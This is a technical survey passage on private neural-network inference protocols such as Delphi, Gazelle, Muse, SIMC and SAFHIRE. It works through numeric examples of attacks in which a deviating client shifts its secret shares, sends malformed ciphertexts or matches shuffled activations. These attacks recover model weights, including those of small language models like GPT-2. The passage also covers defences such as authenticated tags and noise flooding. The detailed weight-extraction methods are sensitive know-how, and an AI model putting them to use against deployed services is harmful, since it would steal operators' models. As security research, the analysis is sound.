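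The server must draw a new s for every run, even if the client breaks off after preprocessing and starts again. If the server reused s = (20, 30) for the second attempt, a client that chose the mask r = (5, 7) the first time and r = (6, 7) the second would get y = (23, 22) and then y = (25, 19). Subtracting the first y from the second gives (2, −3), the first column of L1.

### A mask for every slot

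The mask s must also cover the whole ciphertext. Each ciphertext in Gazelle and Delphi holds many numbers in separate slots (2,048 with Gazelle's settings). The server can multiply all slots by a row of weights in one operation, but the products it has to add up are then in different slots. To add them, it rotates a copy of the ciphertext, which moves every number to another slot, and adds the copy to the original.

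Take a ciphertext with only three slots. For r = (5, 7) and the second row of L1, which is (−3, 1), the steps are:

- Products: (−15, 7, 0)
- Rotated copy: (7, 0, −15)
- Sum: (−8, 7, −15)

The first slot now contains −8, the second entry of L1·r. The other two contain the individual products. If the server adds its mask of 30 only to the first slot, the client decrypts (22, 7, −15). The client knows r, so it can divide 7 by 7 and −15 by 5 to get the weights 1 and −3 without breaking any rule of the protocol. Juvekar and colleagues warn that such partial sums remain when the number of slots is not a power of two, and they add a random number to each of the extra slots.

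Xu and colleagues leave partial sums in the slots on purpose. Rotations take more computation than any other operation on ciphertexts, so their server skips the final ones and subtracts a random number from every slot. The client decrypts the slots and adds them up to get its share, and the server adds up its random numbers in the same way. This saves a lot of computation, but it is safe only because the server masks every slot before sending it.

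Packing also allows a subtler deviation. Gazelle can put several copies of a vector into one ciphertext to let the server process several rows of weights at once. If the client prepares these copies, it can make them differ, and different rows of L then act on different masks. Every entry of y is still uniformly random, so the client learns nothing at this point. But the server later applies all rows to the same x + r, so each group of rows effectively acts on a different input. A server that accepts such ciphertexts would have to check that the copies match.

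### The masked input

Sending any other vector in place of x + r only changes the client's input, which even a perfect protocol would allow. The server only needs to check that the vector has the right length and that its entries are below p.

The client could also encrypt one r and use a different one here. This again only changes the input, which the client was free to choose from the start. The same mismatch is harmful one layer later, where r2 hides an activation that the network, not the client, should determine.

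### The choices in oblivious transfer

The weights leak when the client enters y and r2 into the garbled circuit, because nothing ensures that the labels it requests are for the y it decrypted and the r2 it encrypted earlier.

In the altered run that Delphi's simulator could not reproduce, the client requested labels for 17 instead of 22. In seven bits, 22 is 0010110 and 17 is 0010001, so the client requested the other label on the last three wires. Each of these transfers is valid on its own.

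Existing oblivious transfer protocols can limit even a malicious receiver to one of the two labels for each wire. This protection is necessary but does not solve the problem by itself. Without it, a client that obtained both labels for every bit of y could evaluate the same circuit repeatedly with different shifts d and compare the output labels. For a neuron with pre-activation −3, the output labels stay the same for d = 0, 1, 2 and 3, because the ReLU returns zero each time, and change at d = 4. The client would learn the pre-activation without sending the server another message, and it could do this for every neuron in the layer.

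Even a perfect oblivious transfer lets the receiver choose its bit freely. It accepts the bits of 17 as readily as the bits of 22, because it has no record of what the client decrypted earlier. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, the protocol lacks a way to commit the client to the state it received in preprocessing. Xu and colleagues therefore require both an oblivious transfer that is secure against a malicious receiver and a separate check that the client feeds the circuit the correct share.

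### The circuit's output and the final share

When the client returns the circuit's output labels, it can change a bit of the masked activation only by guessing a label it has never seen. With 128-bit labels, a guess succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. Cryptographers call this property authenticity. If the client sends an invalid label, the server aborts regardless of which bit the wire carried, so the client learns nothing from the abort.

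This protection depends on the server receiving labels. If the client decodes the output into bits under a one-time pad and returns only those bits, it can flip any of them. The server then needs some other proof that the bits are genuine. Xu and colleagues describe a general method in which the client returns the circuit's result with a hash of its output labels, and the server accepts the result only if the hash matches.

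The server's last message is its share of the output. The client cannot alter this message, and changing its own y for the last layer would only spoil its subtraction, because that y never goes back into a circuit. The attack still depends on this message, because it gives the client the first readable numbers in the online phase that depend on the weights, and these numbers show the effect of every earlier shift. A server that wants to catch altered shares should therefore check them before it sends this message. In Xu and colleagues' protocol, the client gets the output only if a consistency check on the whole run succeeds.

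| Message | What a deviating client can change | What it gains | What the server would have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption keys | Their structure | Possibly weights, through ciphertext noise | That the client generated the keys honestly |
| Enc(r), valid ciphertext | The value of r | Nothing, if s is new and covers every slot | That any packed copies of r match |
| Enc(r), malformed ciphertext | The size and pattern of the noise | Possibly weights, through ciphertext noise | That the ciphertext is valid and its noise is small |
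| Masked input x + r | The input x | A prediction for another input | Length and range |
| Transfer choices for y | The value before the ReLU | Control over which neurons pass through | That y is the value the client decrypted |
| Transfer choices for r2 | The value after the ReLU | Control over the next layer's input | That r2 is the value the client encrypted |
| Circuit output | Nothing, except by forcing an abort | Nothing | That the labels are genuine |
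| Final share (from the server) | Nothing | Readable results of any earlier shifts | That all earlier checks succeeded |

### What the ciphertext noise reveals

Malformed keys and ciphertexts offer a separate route to the weights that does not involve altered shares. The client receives Lr + s inside a ciphertext, and the mask s protects only the decrypted value. The rest of the ciphertext can also depend on the weights. Gazelle uses the Brakerski-Fan-Vercauteren (BFV) encryption scheme. *XONN* (Riazi, Samragh and colleagues, 2019) points out that the standard version of BFV lacks circuit privacy.

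A BFV ciphertext consists of two parts, a and b. Leaving out some details, a is random and

b = a·k + Δ·r + e,

where k is the secret key, Δ is a large scale factor and e is a small amount of noise. To decrypt, the client subtracts a·k and rounds the result to the nearest multiple of Δ, which removes the noise. In practice, a, b and e are polynomials with thousands of coefficients, but single numbers are enough to show the problem.

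Let Δ be 1,000, and let the client encrypt r = (5, 7) with the noise e = (1, 0). Without the key part, the ciphertexts contain 5,001 and 7,000. The server multiplies them by L1 and adds 1,000·s:

- 2·5,001 − 7,000 + 20,000 = 23,002
- −3·5,001 + 7,000 + 30,000 = 21,997

The client rounds and gets y = (23, 22), the same as in the honest run. But it can also look at the remainders, 2 and −3, which are the first column of L1. The mask s does not hide them, because the server adds it in multiples of 1,000.

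A client can exploit this while following the protocol. Suppose it encrypts honestly and the noise happens to be (2, −1). The remainders are then 5 and −7, which gives one linear equation for each row of L1. A second run with different noise generally supplies the missing equations. This is why the simulator for Delphi's honest client relied on circuit privacy.

The other part of the ciphertext, a, reveals just as much, because the server multiplies it by the weights too. If the client's two ciphertexts have a = 10,000 and a = 0, the server returns 20,000 and −30,000, from which the client can recover the same column.

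The calculation is harder in a real system because each coefficient of the noise combines many encoded weights, and because rotations add their own noise. The small example shows why a proof must account for the noise, but not how many weights a client could recover from a real implementation.

### Noise flooding and its cost

Juvekar and colleagues propose separate remedies for the two parts. The server adds a fresh encryption of zero to the ciphertext, which replaces a with a new random value. To hide the noise in b, they use an interactive form of decryption. The server returns only the new a, the client multiplies it by its key, and a garbled circuit combines the product with b and does the rounding, so the client never sees the noise. This method assumes semi-honest parties and does not ensure that a deviating client enters the correct product into the circuit.

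A more common remedy is noise flooding. Before returning the ciphertext, the server adds random noise that is much larger than the existing noise but small enough for the result to round correctly. In the example, it could add a random whole number between −400 and 400. The remainder of −3 then becomes a number between −403 and 397. Most of these numbers could also have come from a weight of zero. The client can be sure that the weight is negative only when the remainder is below −400, which happens about once in 270 queries.

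That is still far too often. If the weights can change the remainder by at most B, and the flooding noise lies between −F and F, such a telltale value appears with a probability of up to about B/(2F). Reducing this probability to 2⁻⁴⁰ requires F to be about 2³⁹ times B. Gazelle cannot fit that much noise into its ciphertexts. Its ciphertext arithmetic wraps around at a 60-bit number q, and p has about 20 bits. Decryption works only if the total noise is below q/(2p), or about 2³⁹, and the computation itself uses part of this.

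According to Riazi and colleagues, Gazelle's published implementation includes neither the interactive decryption nor noise flooding. They estimate that flooding would require a q of 180 bits and polynomials with 8,192 coefficients instead of 2,048. A larger q makes the encryption easier to break unless the polynomials grow as well. The encrypted part of the computation would take 3 to 3.6 times as long.

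For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the total time would rise from 0.81 seconds to between 1.16 and 1.27 seconds, an increase of 43 to 57%. For a larger network on CIFAR-10, it would rise from 12.9 seconds to between 15.48 and 16.25 seconds, an increase of 20 to 26%. Riazi and colleagues calculated these increases rather than measuring them, using the share of time that Gazelle spends on encryption, which they learned privately from its developers. They had an interest in the result because they were comparing Gazelle with their own system, but they used the lower estimates in that comparison.

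The increase would be larger for a Gazelle client's waiting time. Encryption accounts for 55% of the online time for the digit network, so by the same arithmetic the online phase would take 0.69 to 0.80 seconds instead of 0.33. Delphi does its encrypted work in preprocessing, so the extra time would come before the client has an input.

### Honest keys and fresh ciphertexts

Noise flooding does not automatically work against a deviating client. *Private Collection Matching Protocols* (EdalatNejad, Lueks and colleagues, 2022) limits the proven guarantee of noise flooding to honestly generated keys and fresh ciphertexts, which come directly from the normal encryption procedure.

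The server chooses the amount of flooding based on the noise in an honest ciphertext, but a deviating client can start with more noise. Suppose the client in the example encrypts r with the noise (30, 0) instead of (1, 0). The weight −3 now changes the remainder by −90, and flooding between −400 and 400 gives a number between −490 and 310. A remainder below −400 appears in about one query in nine instead of one in 270. In a real system, the client would have to increase its noise much more to get the same effect, but the server cannot see how much noise a ciphertext contains.

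The keys matter because the server needs the public key to encrypt zero. It multiplies the public key by a small random number and adds a little noise. If the client sends a public key of all zeros, the result is just the noise. The *a* that the server returns is then almost unchanged, and the client can read the weights from it. A server would notice a key full of zeros, but a client may be able to make a bad key that looks random.

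Xu and colleagues deal with both problems at the start of their protocol. The two parties jointly generate the client's keys once, using a procedure secure against a malicious client. The client sends a zero-knowledge proof with every ciphertext to convince the server that the ciphertext is valid without revealing its contents. If such a proof guarantees only a loose limit on the noise, the server has to set the flooding for that limit rather than for an honest client's noise. Xu and colleagues also assume that the encryption scheme has function privacy, their term for circuit privacy.

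EdalatNejad and colleagues consider zero-knowledge proofs impractical for fully homomorphic encryption, at least when a client searches a server's private collection, as in their application. Their server instead adds a term to the encrypted answer that is zero for a valid query and random for an invalid one. For example, if a query should contain only zeros and ones, the server can multiply z(z − 1) by a random number and add the result. For z = 5, this adds a random multiple of 20, which makes the answer useless. The method checks the encrypted number and assumes that each ciphertext either decrypts to a single number or doesn't decrypt at all. It would be of little use for Delphi's Enc(r), because every r is allowed and the danger comes from a malformed ciphertext.

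*Oblivious Online Monitoring for Safety LTL Specification via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2022) describes the same danger for a server that uses a secret automaton (a machine that moves between states by fixed rules) to monitor encrypted data. A malicious client might send invalid ciphertexts or keys to learn about the automaton. The proposed defence combines honest key generation with an additional security property of the encryption scheme, but the paper omits the formal proof.

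### From possible leak to demonstrated attack

Missing circuit privacy can expose real data. *Danger of using fully homomorphic encryption* (2019) presents a practical attack on private set intersection, in which two parties find the entries their lists have in common. The target used BFV from Microsoft's SEAL library without noise flooding, so the party with the decryption key could recover the other party's private data. SEAL had no function for noise flooding at the time, so developers had to design the noise themselves, which requires expert knowledge. The paper calls flooding reasonable and says it adds no significant overhead with larger encryption parameters, but Juvekar and colleagues avoided it because of those larger parameters.

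Nobody seems to have published a comparable attack that recovers the weights of a neural network. EdalatNejad and colleagues think noise attacks have limited practical scope. The set intersection attack is a reason for caution, but its target used no flooding, so it is little evidence of what a client could learn by sending malformed ciphertexts to a server that floods its own.

A client that wants Delphi's weights has little reason to try this route, since it can recover them exactly, and with much simpler arithmetic, by altering its shares. The operator still cannot ignore this route, because a check on the client's shares would come too late to stop it. The noise reaches the client during preprocessing, before the client enters anything into a garbled circuit.

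## Which other private-inference designs share the weakness

Very little of the attack through altered shares is specific to Delphi. Srinivasan and colleagues trace it to two properties that several protocols have in common:

- The client takes part in the computation at every layer.
- Between layers, the two parties hold the intermediate value as additive shares, and nobody authenticates the client's share.

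The first property lets the client interfere at every layer, and the second means the server accepts whatever number the client enters.

Neither property depends on homomorphic encryption or garbled circuits. Suppose a protocol takes shares of u and returns new shares of ReLU(u), by any method. Let p = 101 and u = −3, with shares 79 for the client and 19 for the server. The client adds 10 to its share and enters 89, so the protocol applies the ReLU to 7 and returns new shares of 7, say 60 for the client and 48 for the server (all sums are modulo 101). The client then subtracts 10 from its new share and enters 50 in the next linear layer. That layer receives 50 + 48 = 98, which represents −3, so u has passed through the ReLU unchanged, as in Delphi.

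A design shares the weakness only if the client is one of the two parties that compute on the shares. A client that only sends its input to two servers and collects the result has no intermediate share to alter. Some faster protocols add a trusted dealer that distributes random numbers in advance. This does not prevent the attack, because the client still holds its share between layers.

### Systems with both properties

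Besides Delphi, Srinivasan and colleagues name Gazelle, MiniONN, SecureML, CrypTFlow2 and EzPC. MiniONN and SecureML are early systems from 2017. EzPC is a compiler that turns ordinary code into a two-party protocol, and CrypTFlow2 speeds up the comparisons that ReLU needs. They differ in how they multiply and compare, but all pass additive shares from one layer to the next.

A protocol that computes ReLU directly on shares may first compute a bit b, which is 1 if the input u is positive and 0 if it is negative, and then multiply u by b. If the parties also hold b as shares, the client can flip its own share to turn b into 1 − b. The output then keeps negative values and sets positive ones to zero. Delphi's client cannot do this because the garbled circuit never gives it a share of the bit.

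For most of these systems, the exposure is inferred from their structure. Srinivasan and colleagues report their attack's results by network size and depth, not by protocol. *SEEK* describes the shifts for Gazelle's message order, but its test used a PyTorch program instead of the cryptographic protocol. The SEEK attack needed fewer than 50 queries per parameter on average. Kim and Lee put the total for ResNet-18 at about 500 million.

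There is strong reason to think the other designs share the weakness when they run ReLU networks, since they use the same arithmetic. An attacker would still have to adapt the shifts to each system's modulus and rounding.

It is less clear that secure inference systems for transformers share the weakness. According to *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference*, earlier systems keep the state after every layer in additive shares, so they have both properties, but transformers use other non-linear functions. GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, is almost the identity for large positive numbers and almost zero for large negative ones, so both pass-through and overwriting should work approximately. Softmax and layer normalisation are harder, because each output depends on a whole vector. Adding the same constant to every entry doesn't change the result of either function, so the usual pass-through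 shift has no effect.

### Designs with no share to alter

Not every protocol that assumes a semi-honest client is open to this attack. Srinivasan and colleagues also classify CryptoNets, LoLa, DeepSecure and XONN as semi-honest, but these protocols do not pass additive shares between client and server at every layer.

CryptoNets and LoLa use fully homomorphic encryption for the entire network. The client sends an encrypted input, the server evaluates every layer on ciphertexts, and the client decrypts the final result. The client never receives an intermediate value that it could change and send back. Xue and colleagues therefore describe this approach as more secure against layer-by-layer attacks such as model extraction. The server must still protect the final ciphertext, whose noise could otherwise depend on the weights.

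The client can still choose its inputs, and Xue and colleagues use this to manipulate predictions with three to eight times fewer queries than earlier black-box attacks. Their client makes small changes to an image, starting with its coarse patterns, and keeps each change that lowers the score of the correct class. The attack also works on fully homomorphic systems, but every query is an ordinary image that the ideal service would also accept.

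Removing the interaction makes inference slow. Every operation adds noise to a ciphertext, and in deep networks the server has to reset the noise through a slow procedure called bootstrapping. *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Biswas, Chartier and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of Orion, a recent system of this type, on three image networks. Bootstrapping took 63 to 82% of the inference time. On a single processor thread, ResNet-20 needed 866.5 seconds for one small image, and ResNet-34 needed about three hours for a larger one.

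The other way to remove the shares is to evaluate the whole network in a single garbled circuit. The client enters the bits of its input x once, and all later values exist only as labels, which the client cannot forge. If the oblivious transfer is secure against a malicious receiver, the client can deviate only by choosing a different x.

This argument holds only if the server builds the circuit, because a client that garbled the circuit could build one that outputs a weight instead of a prediction. Garbled circuits are also inefficient at multiplication. XONN avoids most of this inefficiency by restricting the weights to 1 and −1, which changes the network the operator can offer.

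### Activations in shuffled order

Some designs let the client compute the activation functions. The server multiplies an encrypted activation by its weights, and the client decrypts the result, applies the ReLU, and encrypts the new activation for the next layer. This avoids both bootstrapping and garbled circuits. Biswas and colleagues give nGraph-HE2 and the hybrid mode of the Concrete-ML library as examples.

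This design has no additive shares, but the client has more power than in Delphi. It can read every pre-activation and replace the next layer's input with any vector, without having to shift anything. Biswas and colleagues show that the client can then recover a layer's weights exactly by using the zero vector and the unit vectors as inputs.

Their own system, SAFHIRE, tries to prevent this by having the server shuffle the entries of a layer's output into a secret random order before returning it. The server reverses the shuffle when the activation comes back. ReLU acts on each entry separately, so the client can apply it without knowing the order. On a single processor thread, SAFHIRE ran ResNet-20 in as little as 114 seconds, compared with 866.5 seconds for Orion.

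Biswas and colleagues consider a client that sends arbitrary inputs in every round. They concede that such a client can learn the values in each column of the first weight matrix and the overall distribution of weights in later matrices. But it would not know which value belongs where, and a layer with 512 outputs has 512! possible orders. They know of no attack that could use the values without their order.

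Kim and Lee tested what those values reveal. They sent the zero vector and every unit vector to each of the 21 linear layers of a SAFHIRE-style ResNet-20. A layer with d inputs takes d + 1 probes, so the number ranged from 17 for the smallest layer to 577 for each of the five widest. All 21 layers together took 5,712. They ran the attack on real ciphertexts from the encryption library behind Concrete-ML, and every recovered value was correct.

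The attack recovered only the sorted contents of each column, not the full weight matrix. For the example layer L1 = [[2, −1], [−3, 1]], the client learns that one column contains −3 and 2 and the other contains −1 and 1. The matrix [[2, 1], [−3, −1]] would give the same answer, although it belongs to a different network.

Each of the 5,712 probes targets a single layer, whereas a query in the Delphi attack is a complete run. One run of SAFHIRE lets the client probe all 21 layers once, so the widest layer determines how many runs the client needs. If the server also changes the order of that layer's inputs for every run, the client cannot choose which column it probes. Kim and Lee calculate that about 5,400 probes would then find all 576 columns with at least 95% probability.

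### Noise and the value of sorted weights

Biswas and colleagues also appeal to differential privacy, a guarantee that random noise makes the outputs for two similar inputs hard to tell apart. Their ciphertexts already contain noise, and shuffling can strengthen this guarantee. Kim and Lee object that the client can decrypt correctly only if the noise stays below half a rounding step, so rounding removes it completely. They add that the guarantee would not hide the weights anyway, because it compares two inputs to one network rather than two networks.

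The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Biswas and colleagues state their theorem only for outputs that already satisfy a form of differential privacy. They say that in exact inference the weights depend on shuffling alone for protection. A server could add enough noise to meet the condition, but this would reduce accuracy. Kim and Lee measured the effect on ResNet-20. With noise at 100 times the decryption limit, accuracy stayed at 82.2%, and the sorted weights still identified the right network among 20 trained copies of the same architecture. At 1,000 times the limit, identification failed, but accuracy fell to 59%.

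The sorted weights are good enough to identify a network, and in a test they also linked all 15 fine-tuned networks to the correct original. There is much weaker evidence that they help a client build a copy. Kim and Lee trained a copy of ResNet-20 on 5,000 of the original's outputs, and adding information from the sorted weights raised its accuracy from 71.6% to 74.7%. The same kind of information from an unrelated network raised it to 74.0%, so most of the gain did not come from knowing the original's weights.

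However, a client may be able to learn more than the sorted columns. In the first layer, the server shuffles only the outputs. Suppose the client sends (10, 0) to L1 and receives 20 and −30 in an unknown order, then sends (10, 1) and receives 19 and −29. The client can match 19 with 20 and −29 with −30 because they are so close. The differences, −1 and 1, are the second weights of the neurons whose first weights are 2 and −3, respectively. The client now has the whole layer except for the order of its neurons, which a working copy does not need. The range of permitted inputs limits how far apart the client can push the outputs, and Kim and Lee did not test this variant.

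### Matching shuffled vectors in language models

*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of matching to transformers. The client sees the input and output of every linear layer, shuffled into a new order each time. It sends the same prompt repeatedly, because a language model accepts only whole tokens (words or parts of words) and the client therefore cannot feed in two nearly equal vectors.

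The activations differ slightly from run to run because common methods for truncating shared fixed-point numbers make a random error in the last bit. If one run gives (0.52, −1.30, 2.07) and the next gives (2.06, 0.53, −1.31), the client can easily tell which entries belong together. Li and colleagues use a standard algorithm that finds the pairing with the smallest total squared distance. At 18-bit precision, it matched more than 99% of the entries correctly on average.

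Once the client has put all the vectors in the same order, it knows a layer's inputs X and outputs Y and can solve

Y = XW

for the weights W. The recovered matrix has its rows and columns in an unknown order, but the order is consistent between neighbouring layers, so the copy works without it.

The vectors are so similar that small numerical errors greatly change the solution. Li and colleagues therefore used 16 times as many runs as the largest layer dimension. They measured the quality of the copies by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better.

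| | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest layer dimension | 2,048 | 3,072 |
| Runs (16 times the dimension) | 32,768 | 49,152 |
| Perplexity of the original | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Perplexity of the copy | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Perplexity of the copy after fine-tuning | 32.43 | 21.15 |

The paper gives 49,512 runs for GPT-2, apparently with two digits swapped. Most of the recovered weights differed from the originals by 0.0001 to 0.01. These errors more than doubled GPT-2's perplexity, but at most six minutes of fine-tuning removed nearly all of the increase.

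Li and colleagues estimate the cost at under one dollar per model. They base this on what commercial services charge per token for ordinary inference, and an operator would presumably charge more for a private protocol. They also warn that accuracy declines as models get larger, and both targets are very small by current standards.

The attack requires both the input and the output of a linear layer. When a protocol privately multiplies the activations inside the attention mechanism, Li and colleagues could recover only a combination of two of the attention matrices, and they left another combination to future work. As a defence, they suggest also computing layer normalisation privately, so that the client would lack either the input or the output of every linear layer. Protecting layer normalisation adds less overhead than protecting softmax or GELU.

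### Honest and deviating clients

Kim and Lee's client deviates from the protocol in every round after the first by sending a unit vector instead of the activation it has just computed. SAFHIRE's threat model explicitly permits this, so the system was supposed to withstand the attack.

The client in Li and colleagues' attack follows the protocol, repeating a prompt and analysing the messages afterwards. Li and colleagues deliberately avoided altering activations, because that would violate the designs' semi-honest assumption and make the attack trivial. Designs that shuffle activations therefore leak the weights even to a client that follows the protocol, whereas Delphi leaks them only to one that deviates. Semi-honest security requires that a simulator given only the prompt and the prediction could produce the messages the client sees, and such a simulator could not produce activations that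 reveal the weights.

The two papers disagree about which other systems are affected. Li and colleagues include STIP, Centaur and PermLLM among the designs that show the client shuffled activations. Kim and Lee say their own attack applies to none of the three, because STIP and Centaur keep activations encrypted or shared, and PermLLM shuffles positions in the text instead of the entries of a layer's output. An operator would have to check the implementation to find out which party sees which values.

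Kim and Lee recommend hiding the layer outputs from the client altogether, and they cite Gazelle, Delphi and CrypTFlow2 as systems that do this. Srinivasan and colleagues list all three as vulnerable. Clients in these systems can still change the intermediate values, even though they cannot read them.

### Hidden states that no text produces

A client can also supply an intermediate value by design. *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* presents Marill, a system for companies that adapt a public language model to their own data. The company retrains only the last layers. The client runs the public layers on its own computer, and the two parties use a secure protocol only for the private ones. If half the layers are public, the overhead of the secure part falls by about half.

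The client then enters the hidden state that the last public layer produces, but a deviating client could enter anything of the right size. Such a client directly controls the input of the first private layer, but cannot pass values through the layers after it.

Even this limited control could help an attacker, because many black-box attacks compare the outputs for inputs that are extremely close together. An attacker can easily choose such inputs when supplying hidden states, but cannot do so with whole tokens. The private part is also shorter than the full model. But the paper does not demonstrate an attack.

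If the ideal service accepts only text, it would refuse a crafted hidden state that matches no token sequence. The paper leaves open whether such states exist, but claims in a footnote that there are far more possible token sequences than hidden states. A simple count suggests the reverse. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 2⁹⁰ sequences of six tokens, while a single vector with 3,200 entries has 2³²⁰⁰ possible values even if each entry can only be 0 or 1. Nearly all the vectors a client could enter would therefore match no short text.

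The proposed remedy is a zero-knowledge proof of knowledge. When the client sends its first hidden state, it must prove that it knows a token sequence of the right length that produces this state, without revealing the sequence. Proving only that such a sequence exists would be weaker, because a client might then use a state without being able to find a sequence that produces it.

Later tokens need a second check, because the client could otherwise replace a generated token and steer the text. Along with each token, the secure protocol gives the client a commitment, which fixes the token without revealing it, and the random number needed to open the commitment. When the client enters the next hidden state, it proves that the state comes from the committed token. If any proof fails, the protocol aborts.

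The proofs also make it possible to simulate a deviating client. The simulator can extract the token sequence from the client's proof and send it to the ideal service, which accepts only text. This covers the hidden state as it enters the private layers, but not the shares that the client holds inside those layers. The paper assumes that the underlying protocol is already secure against malicious parties.

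## Checks that bind the client to its shares

A repaired protocol can still give the client a share of every hidden value, as long as the server can detect a changed share. Srinivasan and colleagues published such a protocol, Muse, together with their attack. Muse tags the numbers the client holds, and the client cannot produce a valid tag for any other number.

### A tag under a secret key

The server draws a secret key α at random from the numbers 0 to p − 1. Every hidden value u has a tag αu, and the two parties hold additive shares of both. A share of u together with a share of its tag is called an authenticated share. The client's share of the tag is random on its own, so it doesn't reveal α.

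If the client adds a shift d to its share of u, the hidden value becomes u + d. The matching tag is

α(u + d) = αu + αd,

so the client also has to add αd to its share of the tag, and it doesn't know α.

In the honest example run with p = 101, the second pre-activation was −3, with shares 19 for the server and 79 for the client. If the key α is 17, the tag is 17·(−3) = −51, or 50 modulo 101, which the server and client might hold as 20 and 30. To pass the −3 through the ReLU, the client adds 10 to its 79, which changes the hidden value to 7. The tag for 7 is 17·7 = 119, or 18 modulo 101, so the client would also have to add 17·10 = 170, or 69 modulo 101, to its tag share of 30. With a key of 16 it would have to add 59, and with a key of 18 it would have to add 79. Each of the 101 possible keys requires a different number, and all keys are equally likely, so whatever number the client picks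 is right with probability 1/101. This includes leaving the tag share unchanged, which is right only if α is 0.

Xu and colleagues use a 44-bit prime, so a forgery has at most a 1 in 8.8 trillion chance of succeeding. With a prime of about 20 bits, like Gazelle's, the chance would be about 1 in a million. An operator that wants to keep a small prime p can attach two tags under independent keys, which lowers the chance to 1/p².

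The server needs a new key α for every run. Each failed forgery rules out one possible key, so if the key were fixed and p = 101, the client would know it after at most 100 failures. One key is enough for all values within a run. A client that guesses it correctly can shift many neurons in that run, but it has to guess again in the next run, and recovering a whole network takes thousands of runs.

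The server can hold the key α alone because client-malicious security assumes a semi-honest server. If the server might also deviate, the parties would have to share α so that neither knows it, and computing the tags would take more work.

### Muse releases labels only for a valid share

In Delphi, the client can use oblivious transfer to get garbled-circuit labels for any number it chooses. Muse replaces this step with conditional disclosure of secrets, a protocol in which one party gets a secret only if the inputs satisfy a condition. Here the secrets are the labels, and the condition is that the client's number matches its tag.

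A simple construction shows how the server can do this without seeing the number. Let δ be the tag minus α times the value, as computed from both parties' shares. An honest client has δ = 0. In the example, the client has changed the value to 7 but left the tag at 50, so δ = 50 − 119 = −69, or 32 modulo 101. The server draws a random number ρ, and the protocol gives the client

label + ρ·δ.

The honest client receives the label, while the deviating client receives the label plus 32ρ, which is uniformly random and therefore useless. A practical version also has to handle labels longer than one number modulo p and ensure that the bits the client enters add up to the tagged number.

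Muse catches an altered label request, the message that makes the attack on Delphi possible. It puts the tag on the client's "linear state", the numbers the client holds after the linear part of preprocessing. In Delphi's terms, the check has to cover both y and the mask for the next layer, since the client can shift the hidden value by changing either.

The check happens before the client has an input. A client that fails it gets no labels for its part of the circuit, so it cannot evaluate the ReLU. Once the client has valid labels, the garbled circuit prevents further tampering, so Muse's online phase is nearly the same as Delphi's.

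### SIMC compares two tags

SIMC (Chandran et al., 2022) detects an altered share after the client has entered it. According to Xu and colleagues, SIMC produces two tags for every pre-activation, one from the linear layer and one from the garbled circuit, and compares them.

The linear layer's tag is easy to compute because matrix multiplication preserves tags: L(αt) = α(Lt). The server multiplies both the value and its tag under encryption, then masks both results. ReLU does not preserve tags, because αu can wrap around modulo p and change sign if α is large.

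Multiplying by α inside the garbled circuit would take many gates because the circuit isBoolean, so SIMC works one bit at a time. The circuit adds the two shares and gives the client an output label for each bit of the sum. For each bit, the server draws a random number τ and sends the client two encryptions, τ under the label for 0 and τ + α under the label for 1. The client has only one of the two labels, so it can decrypt only one of the numbers, which becomes its share. The server keeps −τ as its own share. The two shares add up to 0 if the bit is 0 and to α if the bit is 1, which is α times the bit. Each party then multiplies its shares by 1, 2, 4 and so on, and adds them up to get a share of α times the whole number.

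For −3, stored as 98, the bits with the values 64, 32 and 2 are 1. The circuit's tag is 17·98, which is 50 modulo 101 and matches the linear layer's tag. If the client adds 10 to its share, the circuit reconstructs 7, and its tag is 18. The linear layer's tag is still 50, because the server computed it before the client cheated. The difference is 32, which is −αd modulo 101. This difference doesn't depend on u, so the client learns nothing about the weights when the server aborts.

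SIMC produces an authenticated share of ReLU(u) in the same bit-by-bit way. The client encrypts its shares of this activation and of the activation's tag for the next linear layer. If the client alters either share at this step, as it would to make the shift after the ReLU, the activation and tag no longer match. The server computes an encrypted number that is zero only if they match, except in the unlikely case that α = 0.

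At the end, the server combines all these differences into a single check by multiplying each one by a random number and adding the results. Without the multipliers, errors of 32 and 69 would cancel modulo 101. With the multipliers 3 and 5, the sum is 96 + 345 = 441, which is 37 modulo 101, so the server detects the deviation. The client sends its share of the sum, and the server releases its final share of the prediction only if the sum is zero.

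### SIMC 2.0 keeps only the sign test in the circuit

SIMC 2.0 uses the fact that ReLU(u) = u·b, where b is 1 if u is positive and 0 otherwise. The garbled circuit only has to output labels for u and b, and the parties multiply the two outside the circuit. For this they use a multiplication triple A, B and C = A·B, which they hold as authenticated shares. They reveal

G = u − A and H = b − B

to each other. G and H contain no information about u and b, because A and B are random. The parties then use their shares to compute

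C + G·B + H·A + G·H = u·b,

and they compute its tag in the same way.

The final check is the same as in SIMC and catches the same altered shares. But Xu and colleagues describe no tag check on G and H, and they don't list altering them among the things a malicious client can do. Suppose the client adds 1 to its part of H before revealing it. The result becomes u·(b + 1), and its tag becomes α·u·(b + 1), because both parties also use the altered H to compute the tag. The tag is valid for the wrong value, so the final check passes.

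For u = −3, b is 0, and the next layer receives −3, as in pass-through, instead of 0. For a positive u, the next layer receives 2u instead of u. If the client also makes an honest query with the same input and subtracts that query's hidden value from the altered one, the difference is u in both cases. If only linear layers follow this ReLU, the client can do the same subtraction on the outputs.

The server can close this gap by also verifying G and H in the final check, which takes little extra work because the parties already have tags for u, b, A and B. An implementation may already do this, but without this check the published protocol does not seem to meet its claim of security against any malicious client. SIMC computes the whole ReLU in the garbled circuit, so it has no such numbers to reveal.

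### What the protection costs

Srinivasan and colleagues compared Muse with Delphi and with Overdrive, a general-purpose protocol from 2018 that is secure against malicious parties. They ran the tests on MiniONN's convolutional network for CIFAR-10 images. They report that Muse reduces latency by a factor of 21 and communication by a factor of 4.6 compared with existing alternatives. Part of this saving comes from Muse's weaker guarantee, since Overdrive also protects against a deviating server and Muse does not.

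Their charts also show a ratio of about 2.2 in both the preprocessing and online phases, presumably Muse's slowdown compared with Delphi. Muse's main drawback is a 20-fold communication overhead, again presumably over Delphi. Xu and colleagues put both Muse's computation and its communication at no less than 15 times Delphi's. The communication figures are roughly consistent, but a 2.2-fold slowdown is hard to reconcile with at least 15 times the computation.

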